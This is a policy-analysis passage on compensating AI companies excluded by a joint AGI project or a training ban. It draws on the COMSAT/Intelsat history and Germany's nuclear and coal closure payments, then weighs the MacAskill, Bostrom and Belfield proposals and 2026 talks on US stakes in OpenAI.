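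Shares therefore helped the government win the carriers' acceptance, but they did not give the carriers and COMSAT a common interest. The two sides fought over customers, earth stations and cables throughout the 1960s, and the carriers earned far more from those businesses than from their share of COMSAT's profits. An AI company that owned 10 per cent of a joint project and all of its own product business would have the same conflict of interest. If it earned an extra 50 cents in its own business by reducing the project's profit by a dollar, it would be 40 cents better off. Making its directors leave the room when the two businesses' interests conflicted would limit the damage, but the company would still know more about the project's plans than a rival without a board seat.

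### The giveaway complaint

The filibustering senators thought Congress was giving private investors something the public had paid for. Taxpayers had financed the rockets and much of the early satellite research, and the new company would have a legal monopoly on America's part in the system. The bill also guaranteed the carriers half of the shares at the issue price.

Supporters could answer that the carriers paid $20 a share, like everyone else, and could not add the cost to telephone bills. COMSAT had to reimburse NASA for launches, and the FCC had to make sure that savings from satellites reached customers as lower rates. AT&T had itself paid for Telstar. A private company could also draw on the carriers' experience and customers from the start, and it raised almost $200 million without asking Congress for the money. The system reached all the inhabited continents by 1969, in time to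 broadcast the moon landing. COMSAT later reported that the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 before Early Bird to $5 or less, though it didn't separate the effect of satellites from that of better cables.

The critics were right, at least in hindsight, that the $20 issue price was too low. COMSAT's own history says that when the company began, its "chief, and virtually only, asset was a mandate from the Congress". At $60 a share, the company was worth $600 million, about three times the cash it had raised. Most of the extra $400 million must have come from that mandate and from what investors expected it to earn. The carriers, which held half the shares, had a paper gain of $200 million, including about $116 million for AT&T. Some of the gain was a reward for risk, since the first satellite might have failed and the first operating profit came only at the end of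 1967. But demand exceeded supply on the first day, so the company could probably have charged more.

Reimbursing NASA for launches did not repay the public for earlier research, either. The government could have taken some of the shares in return for that research, or auctioned the carriers' half, but it did neither. The three presidential directors gave it influence but no claim on the profits. A right to buy shares at a fixed price in a company with a legal monopoly can therefore be generous compensation, even though the buyers pay for them at no expense to the treasury. It is also less visible to voters than a cheque, which probably helped the bill to pass.

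AT&T needed little compensation partly because Congress had excluded it from so little. It lost the chance to own satellites but kept its cables, telephone lines and customers. The ban would have cost it much more if satellites had replaced cables completely. Frontier training is more central to AI companies' business, and shares worth a few years' growth in a new venture would be poor compensation for losing it.

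### How the monopoly ended

COMSAT's privileged position began to weaken while AT&T was still a shareholder. In 1972 the FCC allowed several companies to offer satellite services inside the United States, and Western Union received the first construction permits in January 1973. COMSAT entered this market through a company it owned in equal thirds with Lockheed and MCI, a new long-distance carrier. A decade earlier, Congress had not adopted Lockheed's proposal for joint ownership.

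Intelsat's international monopoly lasted longer. The 1973 agreements still referred to a single global system, but they included a procedure for approving separate ones, and regional systems became serious competitors in the 1980s. In December 1983 the American government was considering an application from Orion, a private company that wanted to offer satellite links across the North Atlantic. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, warned in a memorandum that approval would be the "first breach in the profitable Intelsat monopoly" (Roberts 1983, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting to Discuss the Orion North Atlantic Project*). President Reagan decided in 1984 to allow such competitors.

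Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic in the 1990s, and the member governments privatised it in 2001. Rich countries had lost interest in supporting Intelsat because competition had forced prices down and its rules required it to charge poorer countries the same prices. The US government also had less reason to seek the support of those countries after the Cold War. In 2000 Congress repealed the limits on who could own COMSAT, and Lockheed Martin, Lockheed's successor, bought the whole company.

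## Germany's coal and nuclear closures: payment in return for dropping lawsuits

Germany has made electricity companies shut nuclear reactors and coal-fired power stations without taking over the plants. A ban on frontier training would likewise leave AI companies owning their chips and models. The German government settled on compensation in three ways. It fought the nuclear companies in court for ten years and then settled. It held auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants bid the payment they would accept to close. It negotiated fixed sums with the two main producers of power from lignite, a cheap brown coal burned next to the mine, in contracts that included a promise not to sue.

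### Ten years of nuclear lawsuits

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it reversed the decision and announced an end to nuclear power, as DW recounts. The companies that ran the reactors sued. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the closures but found that the state owed compensation for two kinds of loss, according to a Bundestag paper. The first was money that companies had invested in their reactors between October 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension. The second was the part of their state-allotted electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate because of the closures.

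The court let Parliament decide the method and amount of compensation, but in September 2020 it rejected Parliament's first attempt at new rules. It again did not change the closure timetable, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*.

The government settled with four companies in March 2021, on terms set out in the German Environment Ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. It paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that a company could no longer generate. RWE received €860 million for 25.9 million megawatt-hours. Vattenfall received the full rate on 35.3 million. It sold another 13 million to a rival, E.ON, for €13.92 each, and the government paid the €19.30 difference, bringing its payments to Vattenfall to €1,425 million. The government also paid €142.5 million for wasted investments, divided among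 RWE, E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW. The total was €2,427.5 million.

In return for the payments, the companies ended all their lawsuits, paid their own legal costs and gave up the right to sue again. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, also dropped an international arbitration case. Firms left out of a joint AI project would have many foreign shareholders, some of whom might also be able to bring arbitration cases.

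After 2016 the companies had almost no chance of stopping the closures, so they were fighting only over money. With p close to zero, the bargaining range given earlier shrinks to

F − L ≤ C ≤ F + K

A settlement should therefore be close to F, the sum the state would have had to pay anyway, plus or minus the cost of the lawsuits. For most of the decade neither side knew F, and NucNet (2021) quotes the government admitting that the two sides could not agree on the amount or the terms.

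### Auctions for hard coal

Parliament passed the coal closure law in 2020. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), the law required Germany to cut coal-fired capacity to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2022, 17 by April 2030 and zero by the end of 2038. Owners of hard-coal and small lignite plants could first compete for payments to close. From 2027 the state would order any remaining plants of these types to close without payment.

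The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, ran the auctions. Each owner bid the payment per megawatt it would accept, and successful bidders received what they had bid. The regulator ranked bids, lowest first, by price divided by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt. If the owner of plant A bid €60,000 and the plant emitted 3,000 tonnes a year per megawatt, the score would be €20 a tonne. Plant B, with a bid of €80,000 and emissions of 5,000 tonnes, would score €16 and be accepted first despite the higher price.

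In the first round the government wanted 4,000 megawatts and set a ceiling of €165,000 each. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) reports that it accepted 11 bids totalling 4,788 megawatts, because it took the last successful bid whole. The average price was €66,259, so the bill was

4,788 × €66,259 = about €317 million

At the ceiling, the same plants would have cost €790 million. Competition therefore cut the price by 60 per cent.

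That depended on having more bidders than the regulator needed. The table shows three of the rounds.

| Result announced | Wanted (MW) | Accepted (MW) | Lowest and highest successful bid (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 |
| July 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 |
| August 2023 (final) | 542 | about 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

Too few owners bid in the third round, so every bid won, including one at the maximum allowed. Without competition, only that maximum limited the price. The average rose to €102,799, 55 per cent more than in the first round, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

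The government lowered that ceiling over time to discourage holdouts. Had it stayed at €165,000, an owner could have let others close first, collected some more profit and then bid the maximum against fewer rivals. But the ceiling for the second round was €155,000, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) records. An owner who skipped the first round and won the second could burn coal for about eleven months longer, until December 2021. If it could have won at the ceiling both times, waiting paid only if

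profit from the extra months > €165,000 − €155,000 = €10,000 per megawatt

A drop that small would deter the owner of a loss-making plant but not of a profitable one. The end of payments was a much bigger threat. An owner who passed up €85,200 per megawatt in the final round, or €8.5 million for a 100-megawatt plant, would get nothing later.

Some owners stayed out even then, probably because they expected to earn more by running their plants until the state shut them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) says that the regulator would make up the shortfall by ordering the oldest plants to close without compensation. Staying out therefore gave owners more time but no bargaining power. By Clean Energy Wire's count, the whole programme will have stopped coal burning at more than 40 plants with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts.

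The method worked because the government needed to close a certain amount of capacity and, apart from plants the grid depended on, did not mind which plants closed. The same might be true of the smaller AI developers, but it would not be true of a leading laboratory that the project could not leave running.

### The lignite contracts

The government told the European Commission that an auction would not work for the large lignite plants because RWE and Lausitz Energie Kraftwerke (LEAG) owned 90 per cent of the capacity, so there would have been little competition. Each plant also depended on a neighbouring opencast mine, whose closure needed years of planning. Officials therefore negotiated with the two companies and agreed to pay €4.35 billion in 15 yearly instalments, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. They left out two companies whose plants would close no earlier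 than their owners had already planned.

Parliament approved the contract in January 2021. RWE and LEAG gave up all claims before German courts and international tribunals, and agreed that the state could bring the closures planned for the 2030s forward by three years without paying more. They also accepted safeguards to ensure there would be money to restore the mines. RWE had said it would have sued over closures without compensation, and estimated its loss at €8.7 billion (€5.5 billion in profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs).

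RWE then kept its side of the deal by shutting six units by the end of 2022, before the state had paid anything. The law barred payment until the Commission approved it, which happened only in December 2023. A company would not normally act first when the government might break its word, but RWE had good reason to expect its money because it had a signed contract and the Constitutional Court had twice ordered the same state to compensate nuclear operators.

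In October 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government and RWE agreed to change the contract. RWE would close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038, and two older units would run 15 months longer than planned. Compensation stayed at €2.6 billion, but the government shortened the payment schedule to ten instalments, four of €173 million and six of €318 million. RWE will have received the full amount by 2030, according to its *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023).

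### Did Germany pay too much?

European Union law forbids governments to favour particular companies with public money in ways that distort competition, unless the European Commission approves. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation into the lignite payments in March 2021 (European Commission, *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)*, 2021). To decide whether the payments were state aid, it had to estimate the minimum compensation that German law would have required if the state had simply ordered the closures, which is F in the formula.

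F was probably low. German law distinguishes between expropriation, in which the state takes property over, and a limit on how an owner may use it. Owners must normally accept such a limit without payment unless it places an unreasonable burden on a particular owner, and even then the payment need not cover the whole loss. The state can also give owners notice instead of money. When the Netherlands banned coal power, it paid only the owner of the one plant that had received no transition period. RWE kept its plants, so the Commission treated the closures as a limit on use. The German parliament's research service had concluded in 2018 that the state could probably close older plants that had earned back their cost without paying their owners. Of RWE's 16 units, 13 dated from the 1960s and 1970s. The Commission found that the €2.6 billion gave RWE an advantage, which makes it state aid.

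It then had to check whether the payment exceeded the lost profits. Germany's first calculation assumed that the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years, and used 2018 price forecasts that missed later rises in the cost of carbon permits. Greenpeace, drawing on a study by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, argued that the calculation should use realistic prices, subtract the fixed costs saved by closure and count at most three years' profit. By its estimate, this would justify at most €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG, together 8 per cent of the agreed sum. Even Germany's own figures put LEAG's lost profits below the payment unless the company would have expanded its mines.

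In December 2022 Germany sent the Commission a new calculation for RWE. The calculation counted profits only to the end of 2026, from eight units closing by March 2025, and used prices from the electricity and carbon exchanges.

| Estimate for RWE | Amount |
|---|---|
| Greenpeace's upper limit | €0.15bn |
| Payment, present value | €1.7bn |
| Germany's estimate of profits lost to 2026, present value | €2.2bn |
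| Payment, sum of instalments | €2.6bn |
| RWE's own estimate of its loss | €8.7bn |

On these figures RWE received less than it lost. This depends partly on discounting, because the undiscounted instalments (€2.6 billion) exceeded the undiscounted lost profits (€2.3 billion). But Germany left out all profits after 2026, income from selling heat and the cost of replanning the mines, so it probably understated the loss expected at the end of 2022.

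The loss had looked very different when the parties agreed the compensation. Electricity in Germany cost an average of €30.50 a megawatt-hour in 2020 and €235.40 in 2022. Eight local energy companies complained that officials were using wartime prices to justify a sum they had promised under different conditions. The companies also asked how the sum could stay the same when the closing dates had moved by eight years. They seem right to suspect that officials chose the sum first and did the calculation afterwards. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, said nobody could tell whether the sum came from a formula or from haggling.

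Critics also said that coal power was already in decline. ClientEarth argued that rising carbon costs would have closed most lignite units before 2038, so a fixed schedule might keep some of them open longer. The hard-coal auctions give this some support. The winners of the first round included both units of Moorburg in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and were the most efficient of all, according to Balkan Green Energy News. In the third round, one owner agreed to close without compensation. Owners of modern plants who would accept a fraction of the maximum price to close can't have expected much profit from staying open.

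The evidence from hard coal applies less well to lignite, which is cheaper to burn. RWE told the Commission that its lignite plants were profitable and that it would not have closed any of them early without the contract. For two or three years, the energy crisis then made lignite more profitable than pessimists had expected, but this doesn't show that the 2020 price was right, because nobody had forecast the war. The contract fixed the sum in advance, so the government risked paying too much if coal did badly, and RWE risked receiving too little if it did well.

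The Commission approved €2.6 billion for RWE in December 2023 (EU Reporter, *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure*, 2023). LEAG had to wait until November 2025, and its amount is less certain. The Commission cleared "up to" €1.75 billion to cover fixed extra costs, including support for workers, and lost profits that officials will calculate later using an approved formula (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*). An earlier agreement in principle had put the fixed part at about €1.2 billion (Nordot, *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out*), so about €550 million depends on how profitable coal turns out to be. LEAG had argued that such adjustments would destroy the certainty the contract was meant to provide. Any EU government that compensated an AI company could face the same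 review, and the company might have to stop work years before it knew how much it would be paid.

The local energy companies also objected because they feared that RWE, which stayed in business, would use the money to dominate the renewable power market. An excluded AI firm with billions in compensation could likewise buy up competitors in robotics or software.

### The government's reply: paying for peace

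The German government rejected the comparison with what a court might have awarded, because it thought the contract had secured more than the closures. In 2019 a commission representing industry, unions, regions and environmental groups had recommended a negotiated exit, and officials feared that opponents would obstruct the plan without one. The fixed timetable let mining regions prepare for the loss of jobs. The waiver protected the budget from future claims, though ministers admitted that it was hard to value. They also doubted that a law could have given them the right to close plants three years early without paying.

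As a rough test, suppose a court would have awarded RWE either Greenpeace's €154 million or the full €8.7 billion. The expected award equals the €2.6 billion payment if the larger figure has a 29 per cent chance. It equals the payment's present value of €1.7 billion if that chance is 18 per cent. Even 18 per cent looks high, because constitutional compensation in Germany does not aim to cover the whole loss. Unless a court would have awarded well above Greenpeace's figure, the government paid a good deal just to end the legal dispute.

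Ten years of nuclear lawsuits raised the compensation bill without changing the closure dates. This weakens the ministers' argument to the Commission that the coal waiver made the emissions cut reliable because RWE and LEAG could not delay closures in court. The waiver was more useful as protection against an unknown bill, which had come to €2.4 billion in the nuclear case.

The argument about acceptance is stronger, but the owners received only part of the money. Balkan Green Energy News put the planned cost of the whole coal exit at €40 billion, including support for workers and investment in the mining regions. The €4.35 billion for RWE and LEAG was about 11 per cent of that. Miners, their unions and the eastern states, like the companies, were among those best placed to block the plan, and they might have been harder to win over if the government had paid only the shareholders.

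## Proposals to give AI companies shares in a joint project

The German government agreed a sum in compensation with each power company, but people who design joint AI projects have said much less about compensation. When they propose anything for AI companies, it is usually a chance to buy shares or win the development work, much as Congress offered the telephone companies and satellite makers in 1962.

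### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote and named after the satellite consortium. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would divide the equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | How it gets the shares |
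|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The other eight founders | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Receive them, half shared equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Buy them in stages |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained models above the computing limit without permission and has not attacked a member. Selling the last block of shares in stages would pay for successive training runs.

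MacAskill argues that letting companies in would make the plan "more palatable to the private sector" and raise more capital. He would keep companies off the board of governors to make the project more acceptable to governments, and only countries would vote.

Company shares would still affect the balance between governments. If companies and individuals own x per cent of the equity and their shares don't count in votes, then

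American share of the votes = 52 / (100 − x)

This is 52 per cent with no company shares and exactly two-thirds when x reaches 22. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, such as choosing the lab or releasing a model's weights. MacAskill's outline also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits this condition. Without it, the other governments would have good reason to limit how much companies could buy.

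MacAskill is inconsistent about which companies may join. In his outline, any company that buys equity and accepts the rules can become a member. The draft treaty invites only companies with a market value above $1 trillion, though a later clause lets companies and individuals buy equity and doesn't mention the threshold. If the threshold applies, Alphabet could buy in, which would benefit its subsidiary Google DeepMind, but a smaller independent lab could not. The smaller lab would probably suffer more from the ban because it has no search engine or cloud business to fall back on. If the threshold doesn't apply, the smaller lab could buy in, but it would have to raise the money just as its investors saw it losing its main business.

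### A right to buy is not compensation

On either reading, the company pays for its shares. The plan does not compensate it for the business that the ban destroys, and MacAskill does not estimate what that business is worth.

The value of the offer depends on how far the project's worth exceeds its cost. Suppose the project raises I in total and is later worth W. If countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10 per cent, the other shareholders pay the whole cost for 90 per cent of the equity. A company that buys a fraction s of the project therefore gains

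gain = s × (W − I / 0.9)

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raises that much, a 5 per cent stake costs about $56 billion.

| Project later worth | Value of a 5% stake | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $50bn | −$6bn |
| $3tn | $150bn | $94bn |
| $6.3tn | $315bn | $259bn |
| $19tn | $950bn | $894bn |

COMSAT shares tripled in about four years, which roughly matches the second row of the table. The hypothetical firm described earlier, with a $900 billion business and a one in ten chance of defeating the plan, would settle for $260 billion. A 5 per cent stake would be worth as much to the firm only if the project were worth about $6.3 trillion. People who expect AGI soon may consider that valuation modest.

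But any other investor could make the same gain. Individuals may buy on the same terms, so a lab's shareholders could buy project shares directly and would receive nothing extra for having owned the lab. COMSAT at least reserved half its shares for the carriers. To compensate excluded firms with shares, a joint project would have to reserve some for them, either below market value or for free.

The plan already does something like this for countries, since those in good standing receive their 10 per cent partly, in effect, as compensation for refraining from frontier training. In a footnote, Forethought suggests that Taiwan might get equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip factories. Member governments could also contribute services or products instead of money. On the same principle, a lab could receive shares in return for its models and data centres, though somebody would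 have to value them.

The development contract is probably worth more to AI companies than the shares. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and MacAskill wants its training runs to be very large partly so that companies will want the work. Choosing the lab is a major decision. The United States could block any candidate, and the nine founders together have 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to approve one. A lab that expected to win would lobby for the contract instead of against the project, which would divide the industry. MacAskill offers nothing to the losing bidders, who would be left like Lockheed after Hughes won most of the satellite orders.

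### What the rest of the series adds

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the organization does not plan to pursue most of this work, and MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress less than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make the systems safe.

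In their history of Intelsat, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar listed membership, voting, benefit-sharing, enforcement and the spread of technology as questions that a similar AGI project would have to settle. They did not list payment to companies that had to stop. They did suggest sharing benefits with different groups inside member countries, so that governments would not become too powerful at home (Forethought). This supports giving companies shares to preserve a balance of power, but it gives little basis for deciding how many a particular lab should get.

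The series also includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for one month once AI passes set thresholds, while governments draft treaties. Forethought's summary of the proposal mentions no payment to the companies. Unless the pause became permanent, it would cost them far less than a permanent ban.

Commenters on MacAskill's note on the forum LessWrong mostly discussed power between countries. One objected that the United States could pass most decisions alone and that the five English-speaking founders could pass the major ones, though major decisions require a two-thirds share that belongs to all nine founders together. Another asked what the project could learn from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Nobody asked what would happen to the labs' owners, although the note proposed banning the labs' main activity (Forethought).

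### Banning less

MacAskill comes closest to an answer in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which proposes a narrower monopoly. Only the project could train models that exceed the computing threshold and are aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at developing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies outside the project could keep building frontier models for all other purposes.

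Governments would also encourage helpful uses of AI, such as forecasting, policy advice and negotiation. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that met a set standard. MacAskill thinks that with subsidies and the right to buy equity, outside companies "might actively benefit compared to the status quo".

A narrower ban could save the government a great deal of money. Suppose the invented firm could keep two-thirds of its $900 billion business, and no court would pay it for the rest. With one chance in ten of defeating the ban and $10 billion in fighting costs, it would accept any outcome worth at least

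0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 600 − 10 = $620 billion

It already has $600 billion of that, so a payment of $20 billion would be enough. Under the full ban it wanted $260 billion.

The banned models are hard to define. MacAskill admits that a law could not specify every prohibited capability, but notes that financial fraud is illegal despite the same problem. Few companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could watch each of them closely, and offenders might lose the right to train models or go to jail. One reader of the newsletter still doubted that anyone could clearly separate banned models from permitted ones. MacAskill also concedes that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. The companies have a bigger problem, because they sell AI for writing software, and a model that writes software well is already useful for AI research. A strict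 regulator might therefore leave them much less than two-thirds of their business.

### Bostrom's alternative: leave the companies in private hands

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations whose shares people all over the world could buy. This would avoid much of the compensation problem because the companies would keep their business. The host country's government, probably that of the United States, would regulate them and could stop a dangerous product. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The industry is already fairly close to this model, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public brought it closer.

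He argues that the people who run, staff and finance today's labs would accept his model more readily than a government takeover or a new international project. He is unconvinced by MacAskill's contracts, because a lab may prefer running its own complete AGI effort to doing part of the work for an international body. The satellite case suggests that some firms are content with contracts, but Hughes made satellites and had no telephone customers to lose. A contractor lab would give up control of its products and research plans.

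The company Bostrom proposes could also give founders control, which MacAskill's shares would not. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand, and founders and other important parties could hold class C. If all the other shares were class A, a founder holding 0.1 per cent of the company in class C shares would have slightly more votes than everybody else combined. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread both votes and profits widely, but wide ownership alone would not ensure that votes were widely spread.

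Most of Bostrom's design is meant to protect the owners from the state. The company could keep some intellectual property in foreign holding companies and spread its data centres over several countries. Several governments could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. If the United States seized the company, the other governments could shut the data centres down. He also expects influential shareholders to oppose confiscation, and he would like states or pension funds to hold some of the shares so that the public does not feel left out. American officials discussed public stakes in AI companies in 2026.

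The British cases only weakly support the idea that wide ownership protects a company. Small savers held railway stock and had an organisation defending their interests, but Parliament still nationalised the railways. Their numbers may have helped them get a good price. Many shareholders under Bostrom's proposal would be foreigners with no vote in American elections, so they would depend on their own governments to defend them.

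### The rivals of a single company

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there are several, the state excludes nobody and owes no compensation. If there is only one, which he calls AGI Corp, he would let the government hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips or by licensing only AGI Corp. AGI Corp could also buy its rivals and merge them into its own work. Official backing would help it raise money cheaply, and the government could waive the competition rules.

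He doesn't say how AGI Corp would decide what to pay. Chip limits would reduce a rival's value before AGI Corp made an offer. A lab worth $100 billion with unrestricted access to chips might be worth $30 billion without it. Its owners would then accept $35 billion and lose $65 billion, even though the sale was legally voluntary. Railway stockholders had made a similar complaint, and here too a fair valuation would have to use a date before the plan became known.

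AGI Corp could use its own shares to pay for a merger with a rival. The rival's owners would then keep a claim on the profits from AGI, and the treasury would pay nothing. Of the methods in these plans, this would come closest to using shares as compensation, though Bostrom mentions mergers only as a way of removing competitors.

### Early owners and the race

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, summarises criticisms of Bostrom's model and his replies. The sharpest criticism comes from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and writer on AI risk, who says the model rewards lab leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that society does not currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for responding to the incentives they had. He would accept higher taxes on their gains, though not rates close to 100 per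 cent.

This is a reasonable defence of people who invested before anyone proposed a ban or a protected company. It works less well for those who invest afterwards, because a promise of protected profits would draw money into the labs. Dai's objection applies to cash buyouts too, perhaps more strongly, since a buyout pays the same people even if AI disappoints. Americans surveyed about a coal buyout raised a similar objection.

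Bostrom also defends his model as fairer than an American national project, which would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He calculates about 0.96 for the national project and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, even compared with a project that shares nothing abroad. MacAskill's plan would divide 5 per cent of the equity between countries according to population, so poor people would have a claim through their governments without buying anything.

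Other critics objected that Bostrom's model changes little and would not lead towards a pause. He answers that governments could add safety rules to it, but that people who want a pause need a different proposal. He also hopes that rival countries would feel less need to race if they owned part of the leading company, but admits that this is not currently enough to make them give up their own projects.

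For companies, the choice between one developer and several matters more. With several developers, Bostrom's model needs no compensation, but it keeps the commercial race that a joint project should end. A single protected company could slow down when its systems became dangerous, but its excluded rivals would have the same reasons to oppose the arrangement as they would under MacAskill's plan.

A third group of critics doubted that the American government could make a credible promise to investors. Bostrom pointed to the strong demand for American bonds. That demand is fair evidence that investors expect the government to pay its debts, but weaker evidence that a president would leave a company alone once it had built AGI. The British Treasury, for example, kept paying interest on its railway stock while governments nationalised the steel industry, sold it and nationalised it again.

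Algon also rates how willing today's AI companies would be to accept each model. The ratings are medium-high for a model with several companies, medium for one with a single company, and low for a project like the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat. They are partly Algon's own judgement, not a survey of the companies. Algon's Intelsat model allows only governments to invest, but MacAskill's later version would let companies buy shares, so they might be somewhat more willing to accept it.

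### Two other plans, and the owners of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The companies could profit from frontier AI inside the project, so that they join willingly and don't delay it with lawsuits. He rejects nationalisation because the government would have to either pay market value, which he puts in the trillions, or seize the companies and face strong legal and political opposition.

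He also argues that the stock market gives the companies some protection even without lobbying, because no American government would want the fall in share prices that a ban could cause. Much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, and technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a ban halved the value of that third, the index would fall by about 17 per cent even if nothing else changed.

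Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which places allied countries in three tiers according to what they contribute. A country's tier affects its access to technology, its right to bid for subcontracts and its place in the delivery order for aircraft. Belfield does not say what share of the profits an AI company would receive. Companies would probably have a right to consultation but no vote, and could leave if they disliked the terms. That freedom would reassure them, but a project that needs a monopoly could not let a leading lab leave and resume training on its own. Belfield ranks his partnership as less feasible than either a private or an American government project.

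His separate agreement on advanced chips would require makers and cloud companies to register them, accept audits and eventually build in controls that could switch off diverted chips. None of its four phases includes payment to the chips' owners. Forethought offers the makers more, because governments could promise to buy a very large number of chips in advance. Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would then have more certainty about future sales. MacAskill also wants suppliers to refuse countries that are not in good standing, and argues that suppliers would not lose sales overall if total demand for chips rose massively. The promise to buy new chips would not help a cloud company with a data centre full of older ones unless the project rented them.

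Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has proposed a "CERN for AI". In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he leaves open what incentives companies and countries would have to take part, and whether governments would start from scratch or build on the existing industry. If they started from scratch, every current lab would be excluded, and the compensation bill would be at its largest.

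## The 2026 talks on US government stakes in AI companies

The plans described so far would let AI companies buy shares in a project that governments control. In 2026 OpenAI and the American government instead discussed having the company give some of its own shares to the public. The talks show how much equity one leading developer would offer when it wanted the government's goodwill, but not what a company would accept for giving up its business, because they did not involve a ban on frontier training.

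### OpenAI's wealth fund and the 5 per cent offer

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas for an age of superintelligent AI (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). One was a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI did not specify how the fund would get its starting capital. Altman had earlier suggested a yearly tax on large companies of 2.5 per cent of their market value, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay it, the fund would own about 5 per cent of each company after two years and half after about 27 years.

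OpenAI described the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic dismissed them as marketing in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. But Altman had been privately discussing a government stake for more than a year. He first took the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026).

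President Trump publicly took up the idea on June 5, telling reporters that a stake would make Americans partners in the AI revolution, which would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as possible partners (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026).

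On 2 July the Financial Times published details of the talks from unnamed sources, which Ziady (2026) summarised for CNN in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Under the reported plan, OpenAI and the other leading American developers would each put 5 per cent of their equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil money and pays dividends. OpenAI's 5 per cent was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reported that the companies would donate the shares and gave a range of 1 to 5 per cent. A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), so the 5 per cent figure is probable but not certain.

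### The rivals' much larger share of the gift

Altman's proposal would have cost OpenAI's competitors far more than OpenAI itself. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5 per cent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI is worth about $800 billion. At its March valuation, OpenAI would have contributed roughly $40 billion of that, and the other five nearly $760 billion. Google and Meta would also have given away part of their search and advertising businesses, whereas almost all of OpenAI's value comes from AI.

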